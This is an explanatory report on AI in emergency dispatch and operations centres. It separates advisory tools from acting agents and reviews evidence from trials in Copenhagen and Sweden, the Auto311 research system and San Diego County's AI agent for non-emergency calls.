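# From Advisory to Acting AI in Emergency Dispatch and Operations Centres

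## How dispatch and operations centres work, and what it means for AI to act

In a dispatch centre, call-takers answer emergency calls and dispatchers send police officers, fire crews and ambulances. Americans also call it an emergency communications centre or a public safety answering point. Officials from several agencies gather in an emergency operations centre during a flood, wildfire or other large incident to coordinate resources, plans and public information, while commanders at the scene direct the responders.

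Dispatch centres and operations centres both rely on software. For decades, most of it has shown information or suggested a step, and a person has decided what to do and done it. Since about 2025, vendors and agencies have introduced AI agents that carry out steps themselves, such as answering a call, opening an incident record or passing information on. The effect depends a good deal on which step the software takes over and who did it before.

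### One call, from ringing to closing

Ramos, the police chief of Beaumont, California, writes in *Governing AI in emergency communications* that the tools of dispatching have improved but the core model has stayed much the same since the 1980s. A person answers the call, enters information into a system, sets the priority and dispatches an officer. Details vary between countries and centres, but an ordinary medical call shows the pattern. Suppose a woman rings because her father has collapsed in the kitchen.

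The telephone network routes her call to the centre that covers her area, and a call-taker picks up. In a small centre, the same person also sends the ambulance. In a large one, call-takers and dispatchers sit at separate consoles and work from a shared incident record. The call-taker first has to judge whether this is an emergency, and often it isn't. The Salt Lake Valley centre in Utah handles about 1.1 million calls a year, some 600,000 of them non-emergency calls about things like noisy parties and stolen identities, according to FOX 13's *New AI system to field non-emergency calls in the Salt Lake Valley*.

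The call-taker next establishes the location. A landline usually has an address on file, but a mobile phone gives an estimated position, which may cover several houses or every floor of a tower block. The call-taker therefore asks for the address anyway and checks it in the computer-aided dispatch system (CAD), the software that records incidents, tracks units and recommends or assigns them. Software collects the position, but the call-taker decides whether to rely on it.

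The call-taker then works out what is wrong. Many centres use scripted questions that lead to an incident type and a priority. The daughter says her father is "sort of snoring". A trained call-taker may recognise this as the gasping that can follow a cardiac arrest, and will code the call very differently from one about a man asleep on the floor. This step takes more interpretation than any other in the sequence, and the call-taker does it by listening to a frightened person's description.

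The label a dispatcher gives a call also affects what responders do later. Cottrell and Hsiung, in *Is your dispatch center ready for the next wave of public safety*, cite the criminologist Hal Pepinsky, who found that patrol officers' decisions about reporting an offence depended on how the dispatcher had presented the call. If the dispatcher named no offence, there was practically no chance that the officer would report one. This finding about police may not carry over to ambulance crews, who examine the patient for themselves. Still, it is a reason to treat classifying a call as a decision with consequences of its own, whether a person or an AI makes it.

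Once the record has an incident type and location, CAD checks them against the agency's response plan and lists suitable units nearby. The dispatcher accepts the list or changes it, perhaps because a bridge is closed or a crew two streets away is about to become free. Normally, the software recommends units, and the dispatcher interprets the information, decides which units to send and dispatches them.

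The call-taker and the dispatcher are now both relaying information. The call-taker stays on the line and talks the daughter through chest compressions, following a script but departing from it when she says she can't roll him over. The dispatcher gives the crew the address, the nature of the call and any known hazard, by radio or through a screen in the vehicle. When the call-taker types that the front door is locked, the dispatcher reads this and judges whether the crew need to know now. The crew report when they set off and when they arrive, and the dispatcher or an automatic link logs each time.

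Once the crew arrive, they do most of the interpreting. The dispatcher relays their requests, for a second ambulance or for police to force a door, until the crew report that they have finished. The dispatcher then enters the outcome, returns the ambulance to the list of available units and closes the incident. The official record remains, and managers, investigators and courts may read it months later.

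Ramos describes dispatchers both as people who interpret chaotic information and as "information relayers". In the collapsed father's case, the two jobs are hard to separate. Even passing on the fact that the door was locked required someone to pick it out of everything the daughter said and decide when to mention it. An agency that intends to hand only the relaying to software may also be handing over some of this selection.

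### How an operations centre differs

Emergency operations centres work on a longer timescale than dispatchers, who work in seconds and minutes. Many centres are empty or nearly empty until officials activate them for a large incident. Staff then work in planning periods, often of 12 or 24 hours.

Dispatchers and operations centre staff also differ in authority. A dispatcher can send an ambulance without asking anyone. Operations centre staff usually leave command of crews at the scene to an incident commander there. They find the pumps, generators or shelter beds that the commander has asked for, and they decide who gets the pumps when two towns want the same ones. Large decisions, such as ordering an evacuation, generally rest with an elected official or a senior emergency manager acting under local law.

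A dispatch centre mainly sends crews to addresses, while an operations centre produces situation reports, plans for the next period, requests for resources and messages to the public. Planning staff do much of the work of interpreting incoming reports. For example, if one agency reports six closed roads and another reports nine, someone has to work out why. Liaison officers pass information between agencies, and public information officers pass it to residents and the press.

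These differences affect where an AI error would show and how long staff would have to catch it. If software suggests the wrong ambulance, the dispatcher has a few seconds to notice. Staff may have an hour or more to check a draft situation report, though by then other agencies may have copied an error into their own plans. An error in a public warning is both hard to catch in time and widely spread, because the warning reaches many people almost at once.

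### The difference between advice and action

An AI system has acted if it changes something in the world, or in an official record, before a person agrees. Otherwise it is advisory. This test classifies systems better than product descriptions do, because they use words such as "assist", "support" and "automate" loosely.

*How is AI being integrated into emergency communications centers (ECCs)*, a March 2025 fact sheet from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes AI as "a decision-support tool" that centres are gradually adopting. Most of its examples fit that description. Live transcription and translation give call-takers text to read. When a call contains certain keywords, an alert prompts a supervisor to listen in and decide what to do.

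Some of the other uses that CISA lists are less clearly advisory:

- Keyword-based notifications can go automatically to first responders or to a real-time crime centre, a police unit that watches live data. If a message leaves the dispatch centre before anyone there has agreed to send it, that is an action, though a small one.
- Voice assistants and chatbots can help to prioritise calls. If a call-taker sees the ranking and picks the next call, the ranking is advice. If the ranking itself decides who waits, callers feel the effect before any person has looked.
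- The same assistants can direct callers to other information or services. A caller who hangs up satisfied, or wrongly reassured, has received an action even if the software never touched CAD.

An AI-written call summary is advice if the dispatcher must accept it before it enters the incident record, and an action if it goes straight into the record, even if the wording is identical.

For the test to work, agreement must mean agreement to the specific step. A director who approved the software has set limits on what it may do, but has not agreed to send a particular ambulance to a particular house. Silence doesn't count as agreement either. If software assigns a unit unless the dispatcher cancels within ten seconds, the assignment goes ahead without agreement whenever the dispatcher is busy with something else.

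The test applies to each step a product takes, so one product can both act and advise. An agent might question a caller and open a record unaided, then stop at an approval step, a point where it must wait for a person's consent, before it requests a unit. The first two steps are acting and the third is advising. The test also doesn't measure how much is at stake. A chatbot that gives out the opening hours of a fingerprinting office is acting, even though far less depends on it than on a CAD recommendation for a cardiac arrest, which is advice.

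### Four functions, each with its own degree of automation

Human-factors research offers a finer description. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, divided a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each of them to a different degree. Applied to a dispatch centre, the model looks like this:

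| Function | With little automation | With much automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The call-taker asks for the address and types it in | The caller's position and a live transcript appear on the screen |
| Analysing it | The call-taker judges the problem from the caller's words | Software detects keywords and proposes an incident type |
| Deciding | The dispatcher picks a unit from a list of those available | Software selects the unit |
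| Acting | The dispatcher calls the crew by radio | Software alerts the crew and updates the record |

A centre therefore has no single level of automation. It may automate the first two functions heavily and leave the last to people, and much of the AI on CISA's list follows that pattern. At the other extreme, Ramos opens his article by imagining an AI dispatcher that has officers on their way before the caller has finished speaking, without the caller realising that no human was involved. All four functions would be highly automated in that case, but he says this future has not arrived.

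The 2000 paper also sets out a ten-level scale for decisions and actions. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one option. At level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. Higher levels differ mainly in whether the computer informs the person afterwards, and at level 10 it acts while ignoring the person. The line between advice and action falls between levels 5 and 6. The two can look much alike to an operator, since both show a proposal and a button, but if nobody presses anything, only the level 6 system goes ahead.

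The model fits conversational AI a little awkwardly, because one turn of conversation can involve all four functions within a couple of seconds. A voice agent that asks "Is he breathing?" is gathering information, but it is also prompting the caller to go and look. The division is still useful for identifying what an agent does, even where the functions no longer happen in sequence.

### Fixed rules and AI agents

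Software was already taking actions before the current interest in agents. In some centres, an alarm company's computer can open an incident in CAD through a data link. Station-alerting equipment can switch on the lights and sound a tone as soon as a dispatcher assigns a crew. Both are fixed-rule automation, meaning that the software acts when a condition written in advance is met and does not interpret open-ended speech or text.

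An AI agent chooses a series of steps towards a goal and adjusts to the result of each one. An old telephone menu only follows a rule, so a caller who hears "for noise complaints, press two" has to decide whether that option fits. If the caller simply talks, the software has to work out whether "they've been at it since midnight" is about noise or possibly a fight. Ivan Whitaker, executive director of the Salt Lake Valley centre, told FOX 13 that its new chatbot was "just an enhancement" of the existing phone tree. That may be a fair description for the caller, but a call can now also go wrong because the software misinterprets what the caller says.

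In *Integration of Agentic AI with 6G Networks for Mission-Critical Applications*, Khowaja, Dev and colleagues (2025) argue for AI agents largely because rule-based systems respond badly to situations nobody programmed in advance. They think AI that only recommends does better, but a person must still make the final decision and mobilise the resources, which they see as a bottleneck. In their severe weather example, agents would predict how the hazard develops, assign responders and coordinate across agencies in real time.

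This is a proposal, but the researchers built a reduced version with three agents and tested it on a simulated network with historical disaster data and social media posts. They report that it cut initial response time by an average of 5.6 minutes in this experiment, which did not take place in a working operations centre. Their design is less autonomous than its description suggests. Responders see recommendations on a screen and can confirm, change or override them. If the system waits for their answer, it is giving advice. In other parts of the design, agents could act by rerouting communications or broadcasting alerts by themselves.

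An agency can read a fixed rule beforehand and know what the software will do when the condition arises, but it has to learn how an AI agent behaves from trials over many calls, including strange ones. Whether the agent's flexibility is worth the loss of predictability probably depends on the step, because misrouting a question about parking does less harm than sending an ambulance to the wrong town.

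### Adoption by late 2026

*Survey* (Carey, 2026), published by the trade site EMS1 on 3 December, reports that 42% of US dispatch centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI. This is the most recent broad figure, and it comes from the State of AI in Public Safety survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. Respondents thought AI should start with routine tasks such as call transcription, non-emergency calls and translation, and they broadly agreed that it would never replace human public safety workers.

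The 42% combines three stages, and a centre that is evaluating AI may have nothing running, so the share with AI in daily service could be much lower. The respondents were individuals, while the headline is about centres. Unless the survey corrected for this, a large centre with several respondents would count for more than a small one with only one. How well the figure represents the country depends on how the organisers found those 740 people and who paid for the work.

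The 42% does not measure acting AI either. Two of the three starting tasks, transcription and translation, normally leave the next step to a call-taker. Only the third, handling non-emergency calls, readily becomes action. The list also records what respondents thought suitable, not what their centres had installed. Four of the six centres or districts in CISA's 2025 examples were using or testing AI to transcribe, translate, monitor call quality or watch for strain among staff. The other two, in Jefferson County, Colorado, and Charleston County, South Carolina, had AI assistants handling calls on administrative lines. "Using AI" in a dispatch centre has therefore mostly meant advisory AI, though six examples chosen by an agency are weak evidence of the proportion.

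PowerDMS's *New report finds public safety agencies are adopting AI* (2026) gives a lower figure from a wider survey that asked a different question, with 23% of public safety professionals using AI in their daily work. Its 1,975 respondents came from police, corrections, fire and ambulance services as well as dispatch, so the figure does not show how common AI use is in dispatch centres alone. Half of agencies had no AI policy, and 66% had given employees no formal AI training. PowerDMS sells policy and training software to such agencies, which is a reason for some caution about findings that suggest they need both. Nearly 60% of respondents also reported staffing shortages, which Ramos gives as a main reason for dispatch centres to consider AI.

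Adoption is uneven, but acting AI is already common in some places. FOX 13 reported that 24 of Utah's 28 emergency call centres use AI on non-emergency calls, where a chatbot takes details and either sends the caller information or connects them to a person. That is about 86% of the state's centres, roughly double the survey's figure for AI of any kind at any stage.

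## AI that advises and leaves the action to a person

An advisory tool can help the man on the kitchen floor only through the call-taker. The software has to recognise his daughter's words, link "sort of snoring" with cardiac arrest, and display a message while there is still time to use it. The call-taker may accept the message, ignore it, or miss it while checking an address. Randomised trials of such tools in Denmark and Sweden have had rather different results.

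### From speech to a message on the screen

Tools that listen to a call usually turn the speech into text first. This is difficult with emergency calls because callers cry, whisper or talk over a television. Researchers measure accuracy by the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviews 18 studies and reports widely varying rates. In one study, the best of three speech recognisers had an error rate of 42%. In another, which used simulated French calls, a recogniser trained on similar calls had a rate of 16%, compared with 36% for the general-purpose recogniser Whisper.

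A call-taker would struggle to read a transcript in which four words in ten are wrong. Software that only has to classify the call may be less affected by the errors, because callers tend to repeat what matters to them.

The simplest way to use a transcript is a keyword alert, which applies a fixed rule. It reacts to "not breathing", but it may also react to "he's not breathing so heavily now", and it misses "he's gone a funny colour" unless that phrase is on its list. A scoring model weighs all the words together and estimates how likely a particular emergency is. The agency or vendor sets a threshold above which an alert appears. A lower threshold catches more emergencies but also produces more false alarms.

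Summaries differ because a language model condenses the call into a few lines. A call-taker who heard the call can spot an invented detail fairly easily but may overlook an omission. A dispatcher at another console, who did not hear it, has little chance of spotting either. Lee and colleagues list invented content and slow responses among the unresolved problems with language models. Only two of their 18 studies relied mainly on such a model, and both used simulated calls or written scenarios.

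### Cardiac arrest in the Copenhagen recordings

Cardiac arrest is a good test for advisory AI because minutes matter, a call-taker who recognises the arrest can talk the caller through chest compressions, and a registry later shows which patients had one. Arrests account for only about 1% of emergency calls, and dispatchers miss roughly a quarter of them.

In *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019) tested a model, built by the Danish company Corti, on recordings of 108,607 calls to Copenhagen's emergency medical dispatch centre in 2014. Of these calls, 918 concerned a cardiac arrest. The model flagged 84.1% of the arrests, while the nurses and paramedics who had taken the calls recognised 72.5%. The model was also faster, with a median time to recognition of 44 seconds, compared with 54 for the staff.

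The model flagged 117 arrests that the dispatchers had missed, and the dispatchers recognised only 10 that the model missed. However, the model still missed more than half of the arrests that the dispatchers had missed.

The model's weak point was false alarms. It correctly passed over 97.3% of the 107,689 calls that were not cardiac arrests, but the other 2.7% produced about 2,900 false alarms, compared with 772 correct ones. Only about one flagged call in five was a real arrest. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that the model should not send ambulances on its own, and proposed using it as a flag to prompt dispatchers to ask again about breathing and consciousness. They also pointed out that the model had produced its result at the end of each recording, while a dispatcher would need it during the call.

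### The randomised trial

For live use, the model recalculated the probability of an arrest every second from everything said so far. If the probability passed the threshold, a conspicuous alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues tested this in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019 (*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, 2021). The model processed only 169,049 calls, about three-quarters of those the centre received, because its server was too small and sometimes went down.

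When the model suspected a cardiac arrest, the system randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or hid it. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately. The researchers randomised 5,242 calls, then excluded false alerts, repeat calls, forwarded calls and a few other kinds, which left 654 confirmed cardiac arrests.

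Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 cardiac arrests (93.1%) when the alert was visible and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when it was hidden, a difference that chance could easily produce. They were no faster with visible alerts, taking about 1.7 minutes on average in both groups. They began instructions for chest compressions in 64.8% of calls with a visible alert and 61.9% of the others, a difference also within the range of chance.

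The model itself worked about as well on live calls as it had on recordings:

| | Recordings from 2014 | Live calls, 2018–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls examined | 108,607 | 169,049 |
| Confirmed arrests | 918 | 1,110 |
| Arrests the model flagged | 84.1% | 85.0% |
| Arrests dispatchers recognised | 72.5% | 77.5% |
| Model's alerts that were real arrests | 20.9% | 17.8% |
| Dispatchers' suspected arrests that were real | 33.0% | 55.8% |

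### Why accurate alerts changed so little

Part of the explanation is which calls entered the trial. Dispatchers recognised 77.5% of arrests across all the live calls, but 90.5% of those the model had flagged, even without seeing an alert. An arrest that the model can detect is usually clear to a dispatcher too, and the model could not help with the arrests it missed. *When the machine is wrong* (Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the calls to study the model's errors. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, the misses often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports that the patient was breathing normally, and language barriers. These problems would also make an arrest harder for a person to recognise.

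Following every alert could therefore have added only 9.5 percentage points. Based on their earlier study, the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, slightly more than the alerts could have achieved. A rough calculation from the trial's counts puts the alerts' effect between a loss of about two points and a gain of about seven. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely, but it can't show whether the alerts were useless or modestly useful.

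The timing of the alerts probably mattered too. They appeared on average 83 seconds into the call, and dispatchers recognised the arrest about 20 seconds later. When the system hid the alert, dispatchers recognised the arrest about 22 seconds after the alert would have appeared, so they were evidently close to recognising it without the alert. Once a dispatcher has asked whether the patient is breathing, the answer is available to both the dispatcher and the model.

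False alarms are a more familiar explanation, since more than four in five alerts in the trial were false. The low accuracy of the alerts seems a likelier problem than their number, because a dispatcher who has seen several false alerts in a row has a sensible reason to trust what she hears on the call over the next alert. Fatigue from constant alarms doesn't fit the data very well, since the centre's dispatchers saw 2,581 of the randomised alerts in 16 months, or about five a day between them.

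She also could not check whether the tool had picked up the snoring or misheard a word because, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it gave no explanation for its predictions. Blomberg and colleagues attributed much of the result to dispatchers not complying with alerts, and wrote that they should have trained the dispatchers more.

The best evidence for this view is the 22 arrests that dispatchers failed to recognise despite a visible alert, but even these counts don't show whether the dispatchers disagreed with the alert or never looked at it.

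The trial may also have understated the alerts' benefit. The same dispatchers handled calls in both groups, so they could have learned from earlier alerts what to listen for and done better on calls where the alert was hidden. The high starting point and the late alerts seem to explain most of the result, and distrust seems to explain some of the remaining misses.

### A Swedish trial in which dispatchers followed the advice

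Lee and colleagues searched for studies up to August 2026, excluding conference papers and unpublished reports, and found only one other randomised trial. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied situations where two or more low-priority patients were waiting and one ambulance became free. At centres in Uppsala and Västmanland, the dispatcher selected the waiting patients on the screen and pressed a button to compare them. The model estimated each patient's risk from details such as age, the answers nurses had recorded and their free-text notes, but did not use the call audio.

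In about half of the 1,245 situations, the screen then marked the patient with the highest estimated risk. In the rest it showed nothing. Either way, the dispatcher decided who got the ambulance after talking to the nurses who had taken the calls. The researchers counted a choice as correct if that patient turned out to be the sickest, or tied for sickest, on a standard score based on pulse, breathing and other vital signs.

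Here the advice changed dispatchers' choices. When they could see which patient the model had marked, they chose that patient 80.9% of the time, compared with 54.0% when they could not see the marking. Their choices were correct in 68.3% of situations with advice and 62.5% without it. Picking at random would have been correct in 55.7%.

The improvement for patients is much less certain than the change in dispatchers' behaviour. Spangler and colleagues included fewer than the 1,500 situations they had planned. They report that changing the random seed used to fill in missing vital signs can move the result to either side of the usual cut-off for statistical significance. Dispatchers knew when they had not been given advice, and some may have repeated the comparison to get it. Lee and colleagues rated this trial at high risk of bias and the Copenhagen trial as raising "some concerns".

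Several differences could explain why Swedish dispatchers were more receptive. They asked for the comparison themselves when they had to choose. Following it used no extra resources, because the ambulance was going to one of the patients anyway, whereas accepting a Copenhagen alert committed two vehicles. The unaided choice was also only slightly better than chance, which left more room for improvement. Neither trial tested these differences separately, so these explanations are plausible but untested.

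A hospital or city can also introduce AI as part of a larger overhaul. *Implementation of an AI-enabled multimodal emergency care system* (2026) compares emergency cases in Anyang, China, before and after one such overhaul. Median response time fell from 9.8 to 6.7 minutes, and the share of cardiac-arrest patients whose hearts started beating again rose from 20 of 112 to 39 of 126. These improvements are large, but a before-and-after comparison of a whole system can't show how much advice to dispatchers contributed, or whether something else changed in the meantime.

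### When confirmation becomes a formality

Some software falls between an alert and an agent that acts. It listens to the call, fills in the incident with an address, type, priority and short description, and recommends an ambulance. This is still advice, because nothing happens until the dispatcher reads the screen and presses a key to confirm.

However, the dispatcher now checks a judgement that is already on the form, where she used to make her own and type it in. For the man in the kitchen, the form might read "male, 70s, asleep, snoring, breathing", with a low priority. Every word of that is defensible from what the daughter said. A dispatcher who didn't hear the call has nothing to check it against, and one who did may lose her doubt about the snoring when she reads the tidy wording.

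People catch more AI errors when they have more time to check. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) describes experiments by Rastogi and colleagues in which people disagreed with 48% of incorrect AI predictions when given 10 seconds and 67% when given 25. Even with the longer time, they let a third of the errors through. The participants were not dispatchers handling calls, so the percentages may not carry over to dispatch, where a busy dispatcher may have less than 10 seconds.

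The Swedish trial gives some evidence from real dispatching about whether dispatchers weigh a model's advice. Its screen showed red when the model was confident and orange when it was not. The colour was informative, since Spangler and colleagues estimate that dispatchers who always followed the model would have been right in 78.5% of red cases and 67.4% of orange ones. Someone weighing the advice should therefore have followed it more often in red cases, but dispatchers followed it at nearly the same rate in both, 81.7% for red and 80.3% for orange.

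Dispatchers also decided faster with the advice. The median time from comparison to dispatch was 96 seconds, compared with 202 without it, though the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. The marking may have settled disagreements quickly, or the dispatchers and nurses may have discussed the patients less. They still overruled the model about one time in five, so confirmation had not become a formality. But the researchers estimate that always following the model would have raised correct choices from 68.3% to 72.2%, so by this estimate overruling it reduced accuracy overall.

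An agency learns little from the acceptance rate alone. If dispatchers confirm 97% of pre-filled incidents, the software may be excellent, or the dispatchers may have stopped reading them. A more useful figure is the share of wrong proposals that dispatchers correct. To find it, supervisors have to compare recordings with the confirmed incidents or plant errors during exercises. If dispatchers let most wrong proposals through, the approval step adds delay but little checking, and the software is in effect making the decision. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes dispatchers more likely to miss errors as the software improves and errors become rare.

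### The argument from ignored advice

The Copenhagen results could be used to argue that the centre should remove the delay by letting the software send the response itself. The model recognises more cardiac arrests than dispatchers do, and showing dispatchers its alerts hardly helps.

The trial gives this argument some support. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests if they had seen and obeyed every alert in both groups. They would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. A well-staffed service might accept that for a condition that kills within minutes, but a service that regularly runs out of ambulances might not.

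However, the calculation assumes that a dispatcher is present and follows the model's advice, so it does not cover the case where there is no dispatcher. The model scored conversations led by trained nurses and paramedics, who knew to ask whether the patient was conscious and breathing. Its accuracy might fall if software asked the questions, or if nobody did.

Sending a vehicle is also only part of the response. Much of the value of early recognition comes from having someone tell the daughter to start compressions before the crew arrives. If the software only dispatched the vehicle, the call-taker would still have to recognise the arrest and give those instructions. Software that gave them itself would have to allow for most of its alerts being false.

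The Swedish figures support a narrower kind of delegation. Spangler and colleagues estimated that if the model had decided the cases in which it was confident and dispatchers had decided the rest, 71.8% of choices would have been correct, nearly as many as if the model had decided every case. But the analysis was retrospective, and people had already removed the awkward cases. Before pressing the button, dispatchers were supposed to exclude any situation in which the patients' locations, the weather or help already at the scene affected the choice. An agency can therefore learn little from the estimate about software that would have to detect those factors itself.

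Ignoring advice can be the right decision, but the argument also treats it as a mistake. Dispatchers in Copenhagen can alert nearby volunteers to a suspected cardiac arrest, and no AI is involved in the decision. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Study reveals major differences in emergency dispatch of community first responders*, reports that they did so in 57% of 4,320 cases that met the criteria. Fredrik Folke, one of the researchers, pointed out that a dispatcher may reasonably hold back when an ambulance is close, or when bystanders have already begun compressions and have a defibrillator. The data did not record such circumstances. A system that alerted volunteers automatically would have raised the figure to 100%, but it would have sent some volunteers who weren't needed.

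Other omissions probably had no good reason, and the centre tried to reduce them without taking the decision away from dispatchers. It made the activation button easier to reach during a call, and the researchers discussed the findings with staff. Folke reported that activations rose in the following months but gave no figures. An agency whose dispatchers ignore AI alerts could try similar changes first, along with better training and fewer false alarms.

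More activations do not necessarily lead to more survivors. The European Society of Cardiology (ESC, 2026) reported in August that the randomised HeartRunner trial, which Folke led, found no improvement in 30-day survival from Denmark's volunteer responders. The Copenhagen AI trial measured whether and when dispatchers recognised a cardiac arrest and gave instructions, but not survival. To justify letting software send the response, an agency would need a trial in which the software did this and researchers followed what happened to the patients.

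## AI agents that answer and resolve calls

Machines were reporting emergencies to dispatch centres well before AI agents began answering calls. A burglar alarm or a crashed car can start an incident without a caller, and both follow fixed rules. A voice agent's task is harder because it must work out from what the caller says whether anything needs to be done. Most voice agents answer non-emergency lines, and they can complete some calls without staff hearing them.

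### Alarms and cars that report themselves

When a monitored alarm went off, an operator at the alarm company used to ring the dispatch centre and read out the details. The Automated Secure Alarm Protocol (ASAP) replaces that call with a data link. APCO International, an association of public-safety communications officials, developed the protocol with the alarm-monitoring industry. According to APCO's *What Is ASAP?*, the service dates from 2011 and sends the details straight into a centre's CAD system over Nlets, a national public-safety network.

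Richmond, Virginia, one of the first two places to use the link, reported that it processed alarms in 15 seconds or less, down from 1.5 to 3 minutes, according to Security Sales & Integration's *How ASAP to PSAP Provides Faster, More Accurate Dispatches*. The figure is the city's own, but it is plausible because nobody has to dictate an address any more. But the service spread slowly. The City of Champaign's *METCAD 9-1-1 Enhances Efficiency with Implementation of ASAP to PSAP* (2024) records that in October 2024 the centre for Champaign County, Illinois, became only the 148th in the country to adopt it. In May 2026, Motorola Solutions (2026) announced that St. Joseph County, Indiana, had become the first to connect through the cloud.

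ASAP acts without waiting for a dispatcher's agreement, but people are involved before and after it acts. CPI Security's *What Is ASAP to PSAP?* describes an operator at the monitoring centre verifying the alarm before the data go out, and in Champaign County the dispatch staff still decide whether to send help. The operator's check matters because ASAP delivers false alarms as quickly as real ones, and most burglar alarms that reach the police are false, often because an owner has mistyped a code.

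A phone or car whose sensors detect a violent stop can call the emergency number and give its position without an operator in between. Phones usually show a countdown first and place the call if nobody cancels it. This is a sensible default for a driver who may be unconscious, but it also means that a phone can call for help when a skier falls hard and doesn't feel it buzzing. American dispatch centres near ski resorts received a run of these false calls after Apple introduced crash detection in 2022.

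When a voice agent raises a false alarm, it wastes some of a call-taker's time and perhaps sends a crew on an unnecessary journey. Resolving a call that needed a crew is a more serious error, because nobody at the centre knows there was anything to respond to.

### How a voice agent handles a call

Vendors publish little about how their agents work. *Auto311* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives much more detail about a research system built with Nashville's emergency communications department. The researchers used 11,796 recordings of non-emergency calls and tested the system on recordings, not on a live line. Commercial agents are built differently, but they have to complete much the same steps.

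Suppose a man rings to say that "someone busted my car and my wallet is gone", an example the researchers give. The software first turns his speech into text. Auto311 uses the speech recogniser Whisper for this step. The later steps work from this text, so a misheard street name can end up in the report.

Next, the software works out what he is calling about, which developers call the intent. His call is about both damage and theft. In Nashville, 38% of calls involved more than one type of incident, so Auto311 tests the text against each of 11 types instead of choosing one. It repeats the test each time the caller speaks, because people correct themselves. A caller may report an illegally parked car and then notice that it has rusted and lost a bumper, which makes it an abandoned vehicle.

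Auto311 then fills in a report by copying words from the caller's answers. About 72% of the Nashville callers volunteered more than the call-taker asked for, and the software uses such details to skip questions. It asks about whatever is still blank, starting with the details it needs for every possible incident type.

Callers often give their location as a landmark, such as "the McDonald's at Charlotte Pike", and Auto311 records the phrase without checking it against a map. That may be good enough if a person reads the report before anyone acts on it, but an agent that opens an incident or works out which police force covers an address has to look the place up.

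In the last step, the agent may answer a question, text a link, transfer the call, take a report or open a record. If it can't do any of these reliably, it should escalate the call to a person.

To judge reliability, Auto311 runs the same text through its model several times, each time with randomly chosen parts of the network switched off. It accepts the answers if they agree closely enough. Otherwise, it asks the caller to clarify, and after three attempts it transfers the call. Because this method measures consistency, it can accept a wrong answer if the model gives the same one every time.

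In the tests, Auto311 identified incident types with an average F-1 score of 92.5%, a measure that reflects both missed cases and false ones. It did worse on noise complaints (83.3%) and requests to check on someone's welfare (90%). In filling in reports, it scored 0.93 out of 1 on older calls and 0.86 on newer ones, while GPT-4 scored about 0.65 on both. The comparison favoured Auto311, because Chen and colleagues had trained it on Nashville calls and devised the scoring method themselves, while GPT-4 had only a short prompt. Language models have also improved much since 2023. The drop on newer calls is probably the more lasting finding, since any agent trained on past calls will encounter new street names and new local problems.

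### When a routine call becomes an emergency

Callers don't always know which line they need. One of the Nashville recordings begins with the caller saying, "I'm not sure if this is an emergency". Auto311 therefore checks everything the caller says for signs of urgency, using patterns that combine listed words with simple grammar. "He is unresponsive" and "guns are fired" both match. Any match ends the automated conversation and sends the call to a person.

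But if the daughter of the man on the kitchen floor had called the non-emergency line, her words "sort of snoring" would probably have matched nothing on the researchers' list. The researchers acknowledge that the list is incomplete, and they report no test of how many urgent calls it would catch.

Commercial agents rely more on the meaning of the whole statement. Hyper's agent for the San Diego County Sheriff's Office considers everything a caller says in context and does not listen for keywords, according to Jeff Hebert, the office's communications coordinator (Figueroa, 2026, *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI*). *Motorola Solutions Acquires AI Firm Hyper, Launches New Agents* (SecurityInfoWatch, 2026) gives the example of a vehicle breakdown that turns into a collision between several cars, at which point the agent should immediately transfer the caller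 to a 911 specialist. The example describes what the company designed the agent to do and includes no success rate.

Speed matters as well as recognition. Chen and colleagues spliced recorded calls so that the caller seemed to switch from one kind of incident to another, and Auto311 identified the new incident within three further turns of conversation. That is fast enough for a parking complaint but would be slow for someone having a heart attack.

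Most systems also transfer callers who ask for a person or whom the software repeatedly fails to understand. This can get an emergency that the agent did not recognise through to a person, provided the caller persists, but someone who is whispering, confused or polite may not. The agent can only detect a change while the caller is on the line, so once it has texted a link and ended the call, the caller has to ring again.

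### San Diego County

In 2024, fewer than a dozen localities in seven US states were using or testing AI on non-emergency calls, according to a summary by NCJA, an association of criminal justice officials. Many more have followed, and San Diego County is now one of the best documented. Its sheriff's dispatch centre receives nearly 400,000 non-emergency calls a year, and the operators who answer them also answer 911 calls.

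Since March 2026, Hyper's agent has answered the non-emergency line at once and asked what the caller needs. It may complete several tasks alone:

- answer a question, for example about jail custody or a weapons permit
- give the number of the right agency, or text it to the caller
- transfer the call to San Diego's city police, the courts or another office

The agent does not send deputies. It transfers callers to the emergency queue if it detects an emergency, such as a crime in progress, and to a 911 operator if it cannot tell what they need. It can also change the order of the queue, so it affects how long people wait even when staff answer their calls. Captain Nathan Rowley, who runs the centre, told GovTech that a person reporting a car break-in might once have waited behind 10 to 14 callers with questions about jail or permits, and that the agent can now move that person up.

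The office tested the agent for six months, according to the trade site Police1. Staff gave it tens of thousands of recordings, tried to confuse it and reported its errors to the company. It then took live calls for five minutes at a time, then ten minutes, then a few hours, while staff watched and could step in. Winnipeg's police introduced their agent even more gradually. By July 2025 they had run it for a few hours a week over several months and were about to extend this to a few hours a day (Winnipeg Police Service, 2025).

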